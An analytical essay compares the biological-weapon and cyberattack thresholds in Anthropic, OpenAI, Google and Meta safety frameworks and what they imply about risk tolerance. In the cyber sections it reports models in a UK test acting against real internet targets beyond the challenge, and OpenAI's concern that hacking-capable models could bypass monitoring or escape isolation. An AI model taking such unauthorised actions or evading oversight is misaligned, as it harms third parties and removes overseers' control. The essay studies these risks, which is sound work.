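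METR's comparison dates from December 2025 and covers older versions of the Anthropic, Google and Meta frameworks. At that time, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached Meta's critical risk level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta's current framework labels the response to that level "Develop with Mitigations", so anyone coding the frameworks from METR's comparison would record the wrong response for Meta.

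The Future of Life Institute looks for risk tolerances directly. For its 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and a panel of seven experts graded the companies. The index found that thresholds are "rarely quantitative". Under "setting a risk tolerance", the institute lists the severity figures from OpenAI's main framework and Anthropic's compliance framework, and three qualitative risk levels for Meta. It notes that Google doesn't describe its two categories of harm in any detail. None of these entries includes an accepted likelihood, so they are severity floors or thresholds rather than tolerances.

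The panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google's a C and Meta's a C−. These grades reflect how well each company identifies, measures and manages risk. A company could earn a good grade by carefully documenting a high tolerance, so the grades can't be used to rank the companies by risk tolerance.

The Future of Life Institute's entries also changed between editions when the underlying documents had not. OpenAI's framework was the same in both years. In 2025, the institute recorded the High and Critical thresholds as OpenAI's risk tolerance and noted that OpenAI had not explained how it set them. The 2026 entry under the same heading began with OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

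The shift was larger for xAI, another developer whose framework had not changed. The 2025 entry gave its tolerance for biological and chemical risks as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, while the entry in the 2026 index gave it as a risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both entries accurately report something xAI wrote, but the first measures a safeguard and the second measures harm.

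The EU comes closest to requiring companies to state a risk tolerance. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and signatories must set criteria for accepting risk. The Future of Life Institute summarizes this as a duty to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, justify them, and leave a margin for error. The passage of the Code quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is less demanding. It requires signatories to define measurable tiers based on what models can do and lets them add estimates of risk, so it doesn't oblige a company to publish an accepted probability of harm.

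OpenAI says in its governance document, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It considers both when deciding whether to accept residual risk, but it does not give the estimates or the limit on the risk it will accept. OpenAI apparently has the kind of estimate needed to infer its risk tolerance, but outsiders can't see it.

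### Using two coders

The institute's shifting entries are a good reason to have two people code the frameworks independently. Anthropic has four thresholds, OpenAI six and Google seven, and Meta lists eight catastrophic outcomes that a coder can treat as thresholds. With seven fields each, that makes 175 entries, which is a manageable number. The coders should agree on written rules in advance and finish all the entries before seeing each other's work.

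They should report agreement separately for each field. If they agree on 24 of the 25 actors but only 13 of the 25 strengths of help, a combined rate of 74% would hide how often they disagree on the harder field.

Some agreement also happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If they agree on 60% of entries and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.33.

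With only 25 entries per field, kappa will be imprecise, so the coders should also publish both original entries for every disagreement, even if they later resolve it through discussion. They can then run the comparison twice, once with each person's entries. If OpenAI looks more tolerant than Google in one run and less tolerant in the other, the wording of the frameworks doesn't settle which company accepts more risk.

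## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds compared

All four companies set thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. The table summarises them, with known weapons first and novel ones second. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model can do | Company's own response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it | Maintain or improve its current protections |
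| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Give meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Stronger security, and safeguards before external release |
| Google, Tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Assess residual risk before external release |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Add expected harm "at severe scale" | The same assessment with a formal safety argument, and stronger security |
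| Meta, CB 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Substantially contribute to the spread of known, medium-impact weapons | Reduce risk to that of a moderate model before release |
| Meta, CB 2 | Well-resourced groups with high skill | Substantially contribute to the spread of high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | As for CB 1 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace one of a few hundred leading specialists in designing and deploying a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend current protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |
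| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete a full production cycle without humans | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Meta, CB 3 | Highly skilled groups with extensive resources | Substantially contribute to faster development of a novel biological weapon | As for CB 1 |
| Google, novel weapons | No separate level | No separate level | No separate level |

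Google's levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI and Meta leave to further research. OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it decides whether a model has crossed either threshold by testing its biological ability, because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones. OpenAI could therefore miss a model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology.

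### How well the thresholds stand in for risk

The Frontier Model Forum argues in its biosafety paper that thresholds like these are workable proxies for risk. A limit on risk itself depends on estimates of likelihood and severity that are hard to make reliably. A limit on training compute is easy to measure, but compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Ability is harder to measure than compute but easier to assess than risk. Testers can check whether a model helps people past particular obstacles to an attack, using question sets, experts who try to extract dangerous help, and uplift studies. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since one test is unlikely to be conclusive.

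By May 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and the four companies compared here all had some version of the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum, to which all six belong, calls this an emerging consensus.

This is a good argument for using the thresholds to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, which only requires the proxy to rise as risk rises. Comparing tolerances also requires the same level of ability to mean the same level of risk at every company. The Forum doesn't claim this. It concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help, which may make thresholds hard to compare across organizations.

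The Forum also points out that information alone may not be enough, because a person would still need a laboratory and materials. It concludes that the consensus threshold should mainly prompt further assessment or safeguards. A developer that follows this advice builds in a safety buffer, so the risk it tolerates may be well above the risk at the threshold.

Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar attitudes to risk, because the companies read each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework when setting its criteria for which hazards to track.

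### Known weapons: making one and using one

To do harm, an attacker has to make or obtain a weapon and then use it successfully. OpenAI's High threshold concerns only whether novices can "create" known threats, while Anthropic's concerns whether people can "create/obtain and deploy" them.

The difference could be large. In the earlier invented example, a novice's attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Suppose this combines a 1 in 100 chance of making a weapon with a 1 in 100 chance of using it effectively. Suppose also that a model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it raises the chance of making a weapon to 5 in 100 but gives no help with using it, which raises the overall chance to 5 in 10,000. If Anthropic's threshold requires similar help at both stages, a model crosses it only when both chances reach 5 in 100, for an overall chance of 25 in 10,000. The added chance is then 4 in 10,000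 at OpenAI's threshold and 24 in 10,000 at Anthropic's, so Anthropic's implied tolerance is six times as high.

But Anthropic's threshold may not require help at both stages. In ordinary English, a model can significantly help someone make and use a weapon by removing just one of the obstacles. On that reading, the model that helps only with making weapons crosses both companies' thresholds. Anthropic's threshold also covers obtaining a weapon, so a model that helped someone buy or steal one would cross it but might not cross OpenAI's.

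Anthropic's earlier wording was clearer. According to the Forum's list of members' thresholds, Anthropic's threshold in May 2025 covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, so help with any one of these was enough to meet it. The changelog in Anthropic's policy doesn't list the switch from "or" to "and", which probably came with the rewrite of February 2026. If the switch was deliberate, Anthropic raised the threshold. The switch has had little practical effect so far, because Anthropic plans to keep or improve the protections it already applies.

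Meta's wording moved in the other direction. Its 2025 scenario described small cells acquiring "scientific and operational capabilities", while the current one mentions only scientific capabilities. A model can now match the scenario by supplying knowledge, although Meta still lists some operational knowledge among its examples of relevant abilities.

### Known weapons: who gets the help

Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds for roughly the same people, those with some technical education but no special expertise. Google defines actors by their resources rather than their skill, so its threshold might cover both a lone scientist without money and a well-funded group of amateurs.

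A model usually has to do more to help people with less expertise. Microsoft's thresholds for known weapons, as the Forum reproduces them, follow this pattern. Microsoft rated a model medium if it gave some help to a person with doctoral training, high if it gave meaningful help to someone with a science education, and critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person. Models should therefore reach a threshold for skilled attackers before one for novices, if both thresholds require a similar amount of help.

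Among the thresholds for known weapons, Meta's and OpenAI's contrast most clearly. Of the four companies, only Meta has a threshold for known weapons, CB 2, that specifically concerns highly skilled groups. OpenAI's governance document places a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier. Meta could rate the same model high risk if it made a material difference to a skilled group's work on a known, high-impact weapon.

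Whether this reflects a difference in risk tolerance depends on how many skilled groups would attempt an attack. In the running example, 100 novices whose chances each rise by 4 in 10,000 produce 0.04 extra attacks a year. Two skilled groups whose chances each rise by 2 in 100 produce the same number. A company that believed such groups almost never try could leave them out without accepting much more risk. Anthropic gave some indication of its beliefs in a 2025 changelog entry, where it explained that its concern about known weapons involves large numbers of people having access to unguarded models.

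Recent events make it harder to leave skilled people out. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (CBS News, September 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support" biological weapons development. This is weaker than evidence of an attempted attack, but it concerns people with more than a basic technical background. Anthropic also warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Safeguards that stop most novices may therefore stop fewer scientists, and a test on novices may understate the residual risk from scientists.

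### Known weapons: Google's expected harm

Google's CBRN uplift level 1 is the only weapons threshold in the four frameworks that mentions expected harm, so it depends on every stage of an attack. A model that helps people make weapons they still can't use adds little expected harm and may stay below the level. If governments became better at preventing attacks, a given model would add less expected harm, and a model would have to be more capable to reach the level.

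In the earlier notation, Anthropic and OpenAI fix the ability c∗, and the risk R(c∗) varies with circumstances. Google in effect fixes the risk and lets the ability vary. Google's level is therefore the closest of the weapons thresholds to a stated risk tolerance, though Google doesn't give a number for the risk.

Google's wording is consistent with a wide range of risk tolerances. Suppose "severe" means at least 1,000 deaths. If any increase in the chance of a severe attack counts, an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people is enough to reach the threshold, which is 0.1 expected deaths a year. If the expected harm itself has to be severe, a model must add 1,000 expected deaths a year, for example through a 10% annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000. That is 10,000 times as much expected harm. Depending on the reading, Google could be either the most cautious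 of the four companies or the most tolerant.

Google's general definition of a Critical level, at which a model may pose "heightened risk of severe harm", suggests that any increase counts. Taken literally, that would include almost any model that is even slightly useful to an attacker, so Google presumably has some minimum in mind. Its 2025 threshold, as the Forum quotes it, set a loose minimum by requiring a "substantial increase" in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event, but the current level doesn't include "substantial" or a similar word.

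Google looks more cautious if the comparison uses its lower Tracked level instead. This still doesn't show which company acts first, because neither "material risk" nor "meaningful" help is defined numerically.

### What the text supports for known weapons

The wording modestly supports the view that OpenAI's implied tolerance for help to novices is no higher than Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold requires help with fewer stages and doesn't require the weapon to have catastrophic potential. For help to skilled groups, Meta's implied tolerance looks lower than OpenAI's. The wording doesn't show where Google ranks in either case. It also doesn't show how Meta compares with OpenAI on help to novices, because Meta doesn't define a "medium-impact" weapon.

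If "enables" were read strictly, to mean that a novice must be able to finish a weapon with the model's help, the order of OpenAI and Anthropic would reverse. The examples in OpenAI's governance document count against this reading. For the tier with the same wording, they describe a model that gives answers similar to a subject expert's and enables successful troubleshooting, which is well short of helping a novice finish a weapon.

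Whether Meta ranks ahead of OpenAI on skilled groups depends on the baseline. If Meta measures its model's help against what a group could already do with rival models, as it does in its uplift studies, a model could help experts a great deal and still fall short of CB 2.

### Does OpenAI's lower bar show more caution?

If OpenAI does act earlier on known weapons, that might suggest it is the more cautious company. Its practice offers some support for this view. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This adds a safety buffer beyond the threshold's wording.

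However, the two companies may disagree about how hard it is to use a weapon. In the example above, both assumed that a novice who had made a weapon had a 1 in 100 chance of using it effectively. Suppose OpenAI instead believes the chance is 6 in 100. A model that raises the chance of making a weapon from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 then adds 24 in 10,000 to the chance of a successful attack, the same increase that Anthropic's threshold allowed. The two companies would be equally tolerant of risk, and OpenAI would act earlier because it expected more harm from the same help. If OpenAI put the chance above 6 in 100, it would be the more tolerant company despite its lower threshold. Neither framework gives an estimate of this chance.

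Beliefs about warning signs could have the same effect. The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. A developer that shared this view might not act until a model could help with a whole attack, because it would expect to withdraw the model after a minor incident. The belief is open to doubt, since the first serious misuse of a biological weapon might not be small.

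There is also some evidence that the risk at OpenAI's High threshold is not low. OpenAI describes it as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups. A model just below the threshold would presumably carry nearly as much risk without these safeguards, so by OpenAI's own account, the lower bound on its risk tolerance may be substantial.

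So OpenAI's lower threshold supports the claim that it is more cautious only if the two companies hold similar beliefs about how attacks succeed. The six-fold gap in the example is too wide for modest disagreements to erase, but an ordinary difference of opinion about a stage of an attack for which there is little public data would erase it.

### Novel weapons: Anthropic and OpenAI

The thresholds for novel weapons describe much rarer abilities and much larger harms than those for known weapons. A model that approaches a company's novel-weapons threshold has probably already crossed the same company's threshold for known weapons, so it should have safeguards in place. The risk the company accepts just below the novel threshold is therefore the risk that remains after those safeguards. To infer the company's tolerance, an outsider first has to estimate how well the safeguards work against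 skilled teams.

A model meets Anthropic's threshold only if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish. This must also be work for which the team, with only the AI models of 2023, would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a novel threat as dangerous as those in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. OpenAI says such a threat could kill millions, which is similar to the scale in Anthropic's threshold. The second is to use connected equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Full automation of a known biological threat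 would therefore trigger OpenAI's strongest response, but under Anthropic's wording it would probably count as help with known weapons.

The text of the two policies gives some evidence that OpenAI has a lower risk tolerance than Anthropic. OpenAI's threshold requires only that an expert be able to develop the threat, whereas Anthropic's requires that a team be able to deploy it too. OpenAI also halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is better evidence of a real limit than a promise of further protections.

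This order depends on what OpenAI means by "expert", which its clause doesn't define. If the word covers anyone with a relevant doctorate, the expert resembles a member of Anthropic's team, and OpenAI's threshold comes first. If OpenAI means one of the world's leading specialists, the model has to contribute something that even this person lacks. A model could then replace the specialist, and so cross Anthropic's threshold, well before it crossed OpenAI's. OpenAI's governance document further complicates the comparison because its example of full automation extends to deployment, which is more demanding than the engineering or synthesis cycle in the clause.

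Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry than it unconditionally commits to itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that people with harmful aims will not become significantly more likely to cause this kind of catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's own unconditional commitment is to maintain at least its existing level of protection. Its implied risk tolerance may therefore be higher than the limit it would prefer for everyone.

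### Novel weapons: speeding up experts or replacing them

Meta's CB 3 concerns a well-resourced group that can "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a novel biological agent. Acceleration is a lower bar than replacing a specialist. If a group that already includes a leading specialist would need four years to develop an agent, a model that cuts this to two years could substantially contribute to Meta's scenario. The model wouldn't cross Anthropic's threshold unless it also enabled a team without the specialist to develop the agent.

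As written, the thresholds therefore suggest that Meta tolerates less risk from novel biological weapons than Anthropic does, and probably less than OpenAI, which requires that the model "enable" the expert rather than save time. Again, this may not hold if Meta measures acceleration against what the group could do with existing AI models. CB 3 also leaves out novel chemical weapons. Anthropic includes them, although few could do as much harm as COVID-19 because chemical weapons don't spread from person to person.

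Anthropic's May 2025 threshold for more capable actors, as the Forum quotes it, concerned moderately resourced state programmes, and one way to cross it was by "substantially accelerating existing processes". The current threshold instead concerns replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic last revised the wording for novel weapons in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat of concern better.

Opinions differ on whether the 2026 revision raised the threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the revision narrows the threshold to the replacement of human expertise and excludes other ways a model could help. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's view that the change is "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Both could be right, since the revision could state what Anthropic always meant and still be narrower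 than the rule outsiders had read.

The difference matters because Anthropic now has to apply the threshold to very capable models. It ran human and automated tests on one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5.1, and concluded that the model could not replace the necessary specialist expertise. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic tests whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. If so, Anthropic may be applying the threshold more strictly than its wording requires, in which case an outsider who relied on the wording alone would overestimate its risk tolerance.

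### Novel weapons: Google's single level

Google has no separate level for novel weapons, but its CBRN uplift level 1 could still cover them because it depends on expected harm. A tiny chance of a very large attack can therefore count as much as a larger chance of a smaller one. In the running example, 0.04 extra attacks a year that each kill 1,000 people come to 40 expected deaths a year, the same as a 1 in 250,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

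It is less clear whether Google's level covers the right attackers, because it is limited to actors with "low to medium" resources. If a team with millions of dollars counts as medium, the level covers roughly the same people as Anthropic's threshold. Otherwise, Google has no written threshold for the groups most likely to develop a novel weapon. Google says it expects actors with low to medium resources to gain the most from a model's help. That belief about risk could justify leaving out better-resourced groups, even if Google's risk tolerance is not unusual.

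Once a model reaches CBRN uplift level 1, Google's framework has no higher weapons threshold to trigger a stronger response as the model improves. Google relies on its judgement of whether the residual risk is acceptable, and an outsider can't infer a separate tolerance for novel weapons from that judgement. How Google compares with the other three companies on novel weapons is unclear, and a definition of "medium resourced" would clarify this more than any further study of the adjectives.

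## Cyberattack thresholds compared

OpenAI, Google and Meta set thresholds for cyberattacks in their main frameworks, but Anthropic does not. Several of the thresholds mention zero-days (software flaws that defenders don't yet know about) or hardened systems (systems deliberately protected against attack).

| Threshold | What the model can do | Company's own response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Stronger security, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
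| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Stronger security, and a residual risk assessment with a formal safety argument before external release |
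| Meta, Cyber 1 | Substantially contribute to a damaging break-in at an organization with typical defences, for much less money or time | Reduce risk to that of a moderate model before release |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Substantially contribute to automated attacks that use zero-days in popular software, of a kind that expert teams would need a month or more to find | As for Cyber 1 |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Substantially contribute to fraud, extortion and scams on a much larger scale | As for Cyber 1 |
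| Anthropic | No threshold in its main policy | None stated there |

### Faster hackers and automated hackers

The OpenAI and Meta thresholds, as worded, differ most in how they treat a model that makes human hackers much faster without replacing them. Meta's Cyber 1 covers such a model if it makes a damaging attack significantly cheaper or quicker, but both of OpenAI's examples for its High threshold involve automation.

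The forum critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to this, calling the High threshold "pretty vague" and warning that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates their work. Suppose 1,000 skilled hackers each cause $10 million of damage a year, or $10 billion in total. A model that tripled that damage would add $20 billion a year without automating a whole attack. If OpenAI would wait for automation, its tolerance is at least $20 billion a year.

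OpenAI's clause may cover more than automation, since the wording "including by automating" makes automation one example of removing a bottleneck. A shortage of skilled hackers is also a bottleneck, and a model that lets one hacker do the work of three would ease it. But OpenAI gives no example of this kind, so outsiders can't be sure that it would act in such a case.

Another objection in the critique is that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". The concern is how much damage a model could do before reaching it, which depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards work for models between High and Critical. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra met the threshold, less than a year and a half after publishing it, which shows that the threshold was within reach but doesn't resolve that concern.

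OpenAI's High threshold also addresses misalignment, which complicates any inference about the company's tolerance for cybercrime. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass the company's monitoring or escape the isolated environments in which it runs. The response therefore includes safeguards against misalignment, and according to the critique, cybersecurity is the only category that clearly triggers them. OpenAI may have set the threshold lower for this reason than it would have for cybercrime alone. If so, it would tolerate more harm from cybercrime than outside attackers could cause with a model just below the threshold.

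### Many small attacks or one large one

OpenAI describes the risk at its High threshold as growth in "the volume of existing cyberattacks", which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The harm would be spread over many incidents. Unlike California's law, OpenAI's definition of severe harm isn't limited to harm from a single incident, so a coder can reasonably add up the losses across incidents.

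The inferred tolerance depends on the total harm from existing attacks. Suppose existing attacks cost $40 billion a year and losses grow in proportion to the number of attacks. A model would have to multiply attacks by six to add $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". If OpenAI acts when a model would double attacks, it acts at $40 billion of added harm, a fifth of its severity floor.

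Outsiders have a better chance of estimating the baseline for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because cyberattacks happen constantly and victims, insurers and police keep records of them. None of the companies states the multiple of the baseline at which it acts. If they did, a comparison of their tolerances for ordinary cybercrime might be fairly reliable. The records are much less useful for the worst cases, such as the attacks on military and industrial systems that OpenAI associates with its Critical threshold.

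Unlike its weapons level, Google's cyber level isn't restricted to attackers with few resources, so it also covers help to well-funded groups and governments. As with weapons, Google doesn't say whether even a small increase in the chance of a severe attack is enough to reach the level.

Comparing hazards within Google's framework is more informative, because its lower Tracked level covers weapons but not cyberattacks. Google can therefore release a model that adds significant but not severe cyber harm without specific safeguards, but it must first assess the residual risk of a model that adds similar harm from weapons. This could mean that Google tolerates more harm from cyberattacks. But Google says it may add Tracked levels in other areas as its analysis of threats develops, so the difference could also exist because that analysis is unfinished.

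### Meta's test rules

Meta has the most measurable rules of the three companies. For Cyber 1 and Cyber 2, it starts with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The simple exercises have a single target with few defences. The process is as follows:

1. Meta gives the model ten independent attempts at each exercise, without guidance, and measures how likely it is to succeed at least once.
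2. If this success rate is below 75% in every category of exercise, Meta rates the model moderate or lower, and no harder tests are necessary.
3. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it until the harder tests are complete.
4. The harder tests include breaking into a defended network of several machines, automating a step that currently holds attackers back, and exploiting serious flaws in real software.
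5. Meta confirms the high rating if the model succeeds reliably. One of its examples is a model that completes at least one corporate-scale network challenge within ten attempts and sets off no alerts. The other is a model that produces working code to exploit a critical flaw in popular software.

Meta misstates one of these rules. As written, the rule sends models that score below 75% to the harder tests, but the surrounding rules make clear that Meta means the reverse.

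The 75% line is stricter than it sounds because the model gets ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 75% when p is about 13%, so a model that fails roughly seven attempts in eight can still trigger the harder tests. A model that always solves three-quarters of the exercises and never solves the rest would get the same average score, but would be far more dependable for an attacker. The test doesn't need to distinguish the two models, because Meta describes its first round of tests as "sensitive detectors", meant to show when a model needs a closer look.

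The result also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. If anyone could download the weights, Meta also tests what the model can do after further training, since attackers could do that training themselves. Meta could therefore rate the same model moderate if it is offered as a hosted service and high if its weights are downloadable.

Cyber 3, which covers mass fraud, has no fixed score. Meta works with experts to identify what currently limits scammers, such as the difficulty of moving money past banks' controls or running thousands of convincing accounts. It then sets a test for each ability that might remove one of these limits.

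### What a test score adds

A score removes much of the ambiguity in coding a framework. Two coders might disagree about what "substantially contribute" means, but both would record 75%. Outsiders can also run similar tests on other companies' models, using public collections such as Cybench, which contains 40 professional-level exercises from four competitions. If a rival's model scored 90% and the rival released it without harder tests or extra safeguards, that would be direct evidence that the rival acts later than Meta on this measure.

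But a score of 75% only prompts Meta to run harder tests, and Meta may accept considerably more risk than a model at that level poses. Meta still rates a model moderate or lower if it scores 90% on the simple exercises but fails the harder tests, and it considers models with those ratings safe for broad release without specific safeguards. Meta's tolerance is therefore at least the risk posed by the most dangerous model that would fail the harder tests.

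That line is much less precise. Meta says it is based on "reliable and consistent success", but its network example requires only one success in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet that requirement about half the time, which few people would call reliable. The strongest models of 2026 would presumably pass the simple exercises easily, so the vaguer line is the one that matters for them.

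Even if a threshold were precise, an outsider would not know how much harm a model just below it would cause. Suppose that such a model raises the success rate of attempted break-ins from 2% to 3%, and that each break-in costs $5 million. If 500 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, the model adds 100 break-ins and $500 million of damage a year. If there are only 50 groups, it adds $50 million. In the earlier notation, a test score helps an outsider locate c∗, but their estimate of R(c∗) can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

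The harder tests also make it unclear from the published text whether Meta or OpenAI acts earlier. Meta's scenario covers a model that only makes attacks cheaper, which suggests that Meta does. But Meta's network example requires the model to complete an attack by itself without detection, while OpenAI's High threshold has no requirement to avoid detection, which suggests that Meta acts later. The tests are better evidence of what Meta will do than the scenario, since they determine the rating. However, Meta presents them as examples, and the test for automating a single step is less demanding.

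### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's missing cyberattack threshold needs an explanation other than unlimited risk tolerance, because it is not believable that the company would release a model of any hacking ability without safeguards.

Anthropic may accept more cyber harm than its rivals, though not an unlimited amount, but its conduct is evidence against this. It warned US officials about the risk of cyberattacks from a powerful new model (Fortune, 2026), and it kept Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, from general release because of the model's hacking ability. These decisions were voluntary, however, and Anthropic could decide differently next time without breaking its policy.

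Anthropic might instead believe that cyberattacks are less catastrophic than the hazards in its table. The closest it comes to an explanation is an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, on how it chooses its priorities. Anthropic thinks concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its effort across many. It prioritises risks that are likely, could do great damage, and are clearly increased by AI. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless AI seems likely to change the pattern, and higher priority to threats that give little early warning.

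Cyberattacks are common, but they have rarely killed many people, and small attacks can give warning of larger ones. By these criteria, they could plausibly rank below biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion in the appendix, so it is an inference. Zvi finds the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them.

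Other documents from Anthropic fit this explanation less well. In a proposed framework for regulating AI, Anthropic lists offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks that the law should prioritize, next to biological weapons and loss of control. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic could believe this and also believe that cyberattacks do great damage in total but are unlikely to cause a single catastrophe. The regulatory proposal is harder to reconcile with that view, unless Anthropic set a lower bar for "catastrophic" there than in its own policy.

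The remaining explanation, that Anthropic handles cyberattacks elsewhere, has the most direct support. The *Risk Report* names threat intelligence as the team that monitors the use of Anthropic's models in cyberattacks. Anthropic separately examined 832 cases of attackers whose accounts it had banned, and found that they were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. The Future of Life Institute's index also records two cyber thresholds in Anthropic's compliance framework.

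Hacking ability also affects Anthropic's decisions through its threshold for misaligned AI systems. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's second Risk Report has no chapter or rating for cyberattacks, yet calls the subject its "single heaviest driver of change". Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and no safeguards. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The misalignment threshold covers models that attack on their own initiative, while Anthropic's other policies cover criminals who use a model as a tool.

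These last two explanations are compatible, since Anthropic may have put cyberattacks in other policies because it considers them less catastrophic. The explanation that Anthropic has a high risk tolerance has the least support. An outsider could estimate a lower bound on that tolerance without a threshold by finding the model best at hacking that Anthropic has released without extra cyber safeguards, and estimating the harm it could do. Anthropic's tolerance is at least that high if it judged the risk correctly.

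A coder should apply the same rule to Anthropic's missing cyberattack threshold as to other companies' missing thresholds. OpenAI and Google have no threshold like Meta's for mass fraud, although Google's level for harmful manipulation might cover some scams. A coder who interprets Anthropic's lack of a cyberattack threshold as tolerance would also have to conclude that OpenAI tolerates industrial-scale fraud.

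The fraud example also shows that developers' thresholds can differ even when their risk tolerances don't. OpenAI and Meta use nearly the same criteria to decide which hazards to include, and both require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta includes mass fraud, but OpenAI might reasonably have left it out because losses from scams build up gradually and banks can recover some of the money.

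### Google's belief about defence

For models that reach its cyber level, Google recommends protection against theft at "Security level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government to the second level of a scale by the research organization RAND. Google is unusually open about why it doesn't recommend stronger protection. It acknowledges that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. But it expects automated defence and "social adaptation" to follow a theft, and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

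Google recommends the same security level for weapons as for cyberattacks, though it considers theft of the model less likely for weapons and the resulting harm harder to contain. It expects the people who would gain most from the model to lack the resources to steal it. However, it says that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft could be very damaging.

A simple calculation shows how these beliefs can lead to the same recommendation. Let q be the chance of theft each year, H the harm a stolen model would do if nobody adapted, and a the fraction of that harm that adaptation prevents:

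Expected harm from theft = q × H × (1 − a)

Suppose that H is $100 billion in both cases. For weapons, if q is 1% and a is zero, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. For cyberattacks, if q is 10% and a is 90%, it is also $1 billion. The same security level leaves the same expected harm, so Google's tolerance is consistent across the two hazards. An outsider who thinks that adaptation would prevent only half the cyber harm would calculate $5 billion, and might conclude that Google is five times as tolerant of cyberattacks. Because Google has published its reasoning, the outsider can see that at least part of this gap comes from a disagreement about defence.

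Defenders may not adapt so well. They have to know about a theft before they can respond to it, and a government that stole a model would try to keep the theft secret. Hospitals and factories often run old software that is slow to update, even after a fix exists. But a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who maintain the software, and the defenders may get access to it first.

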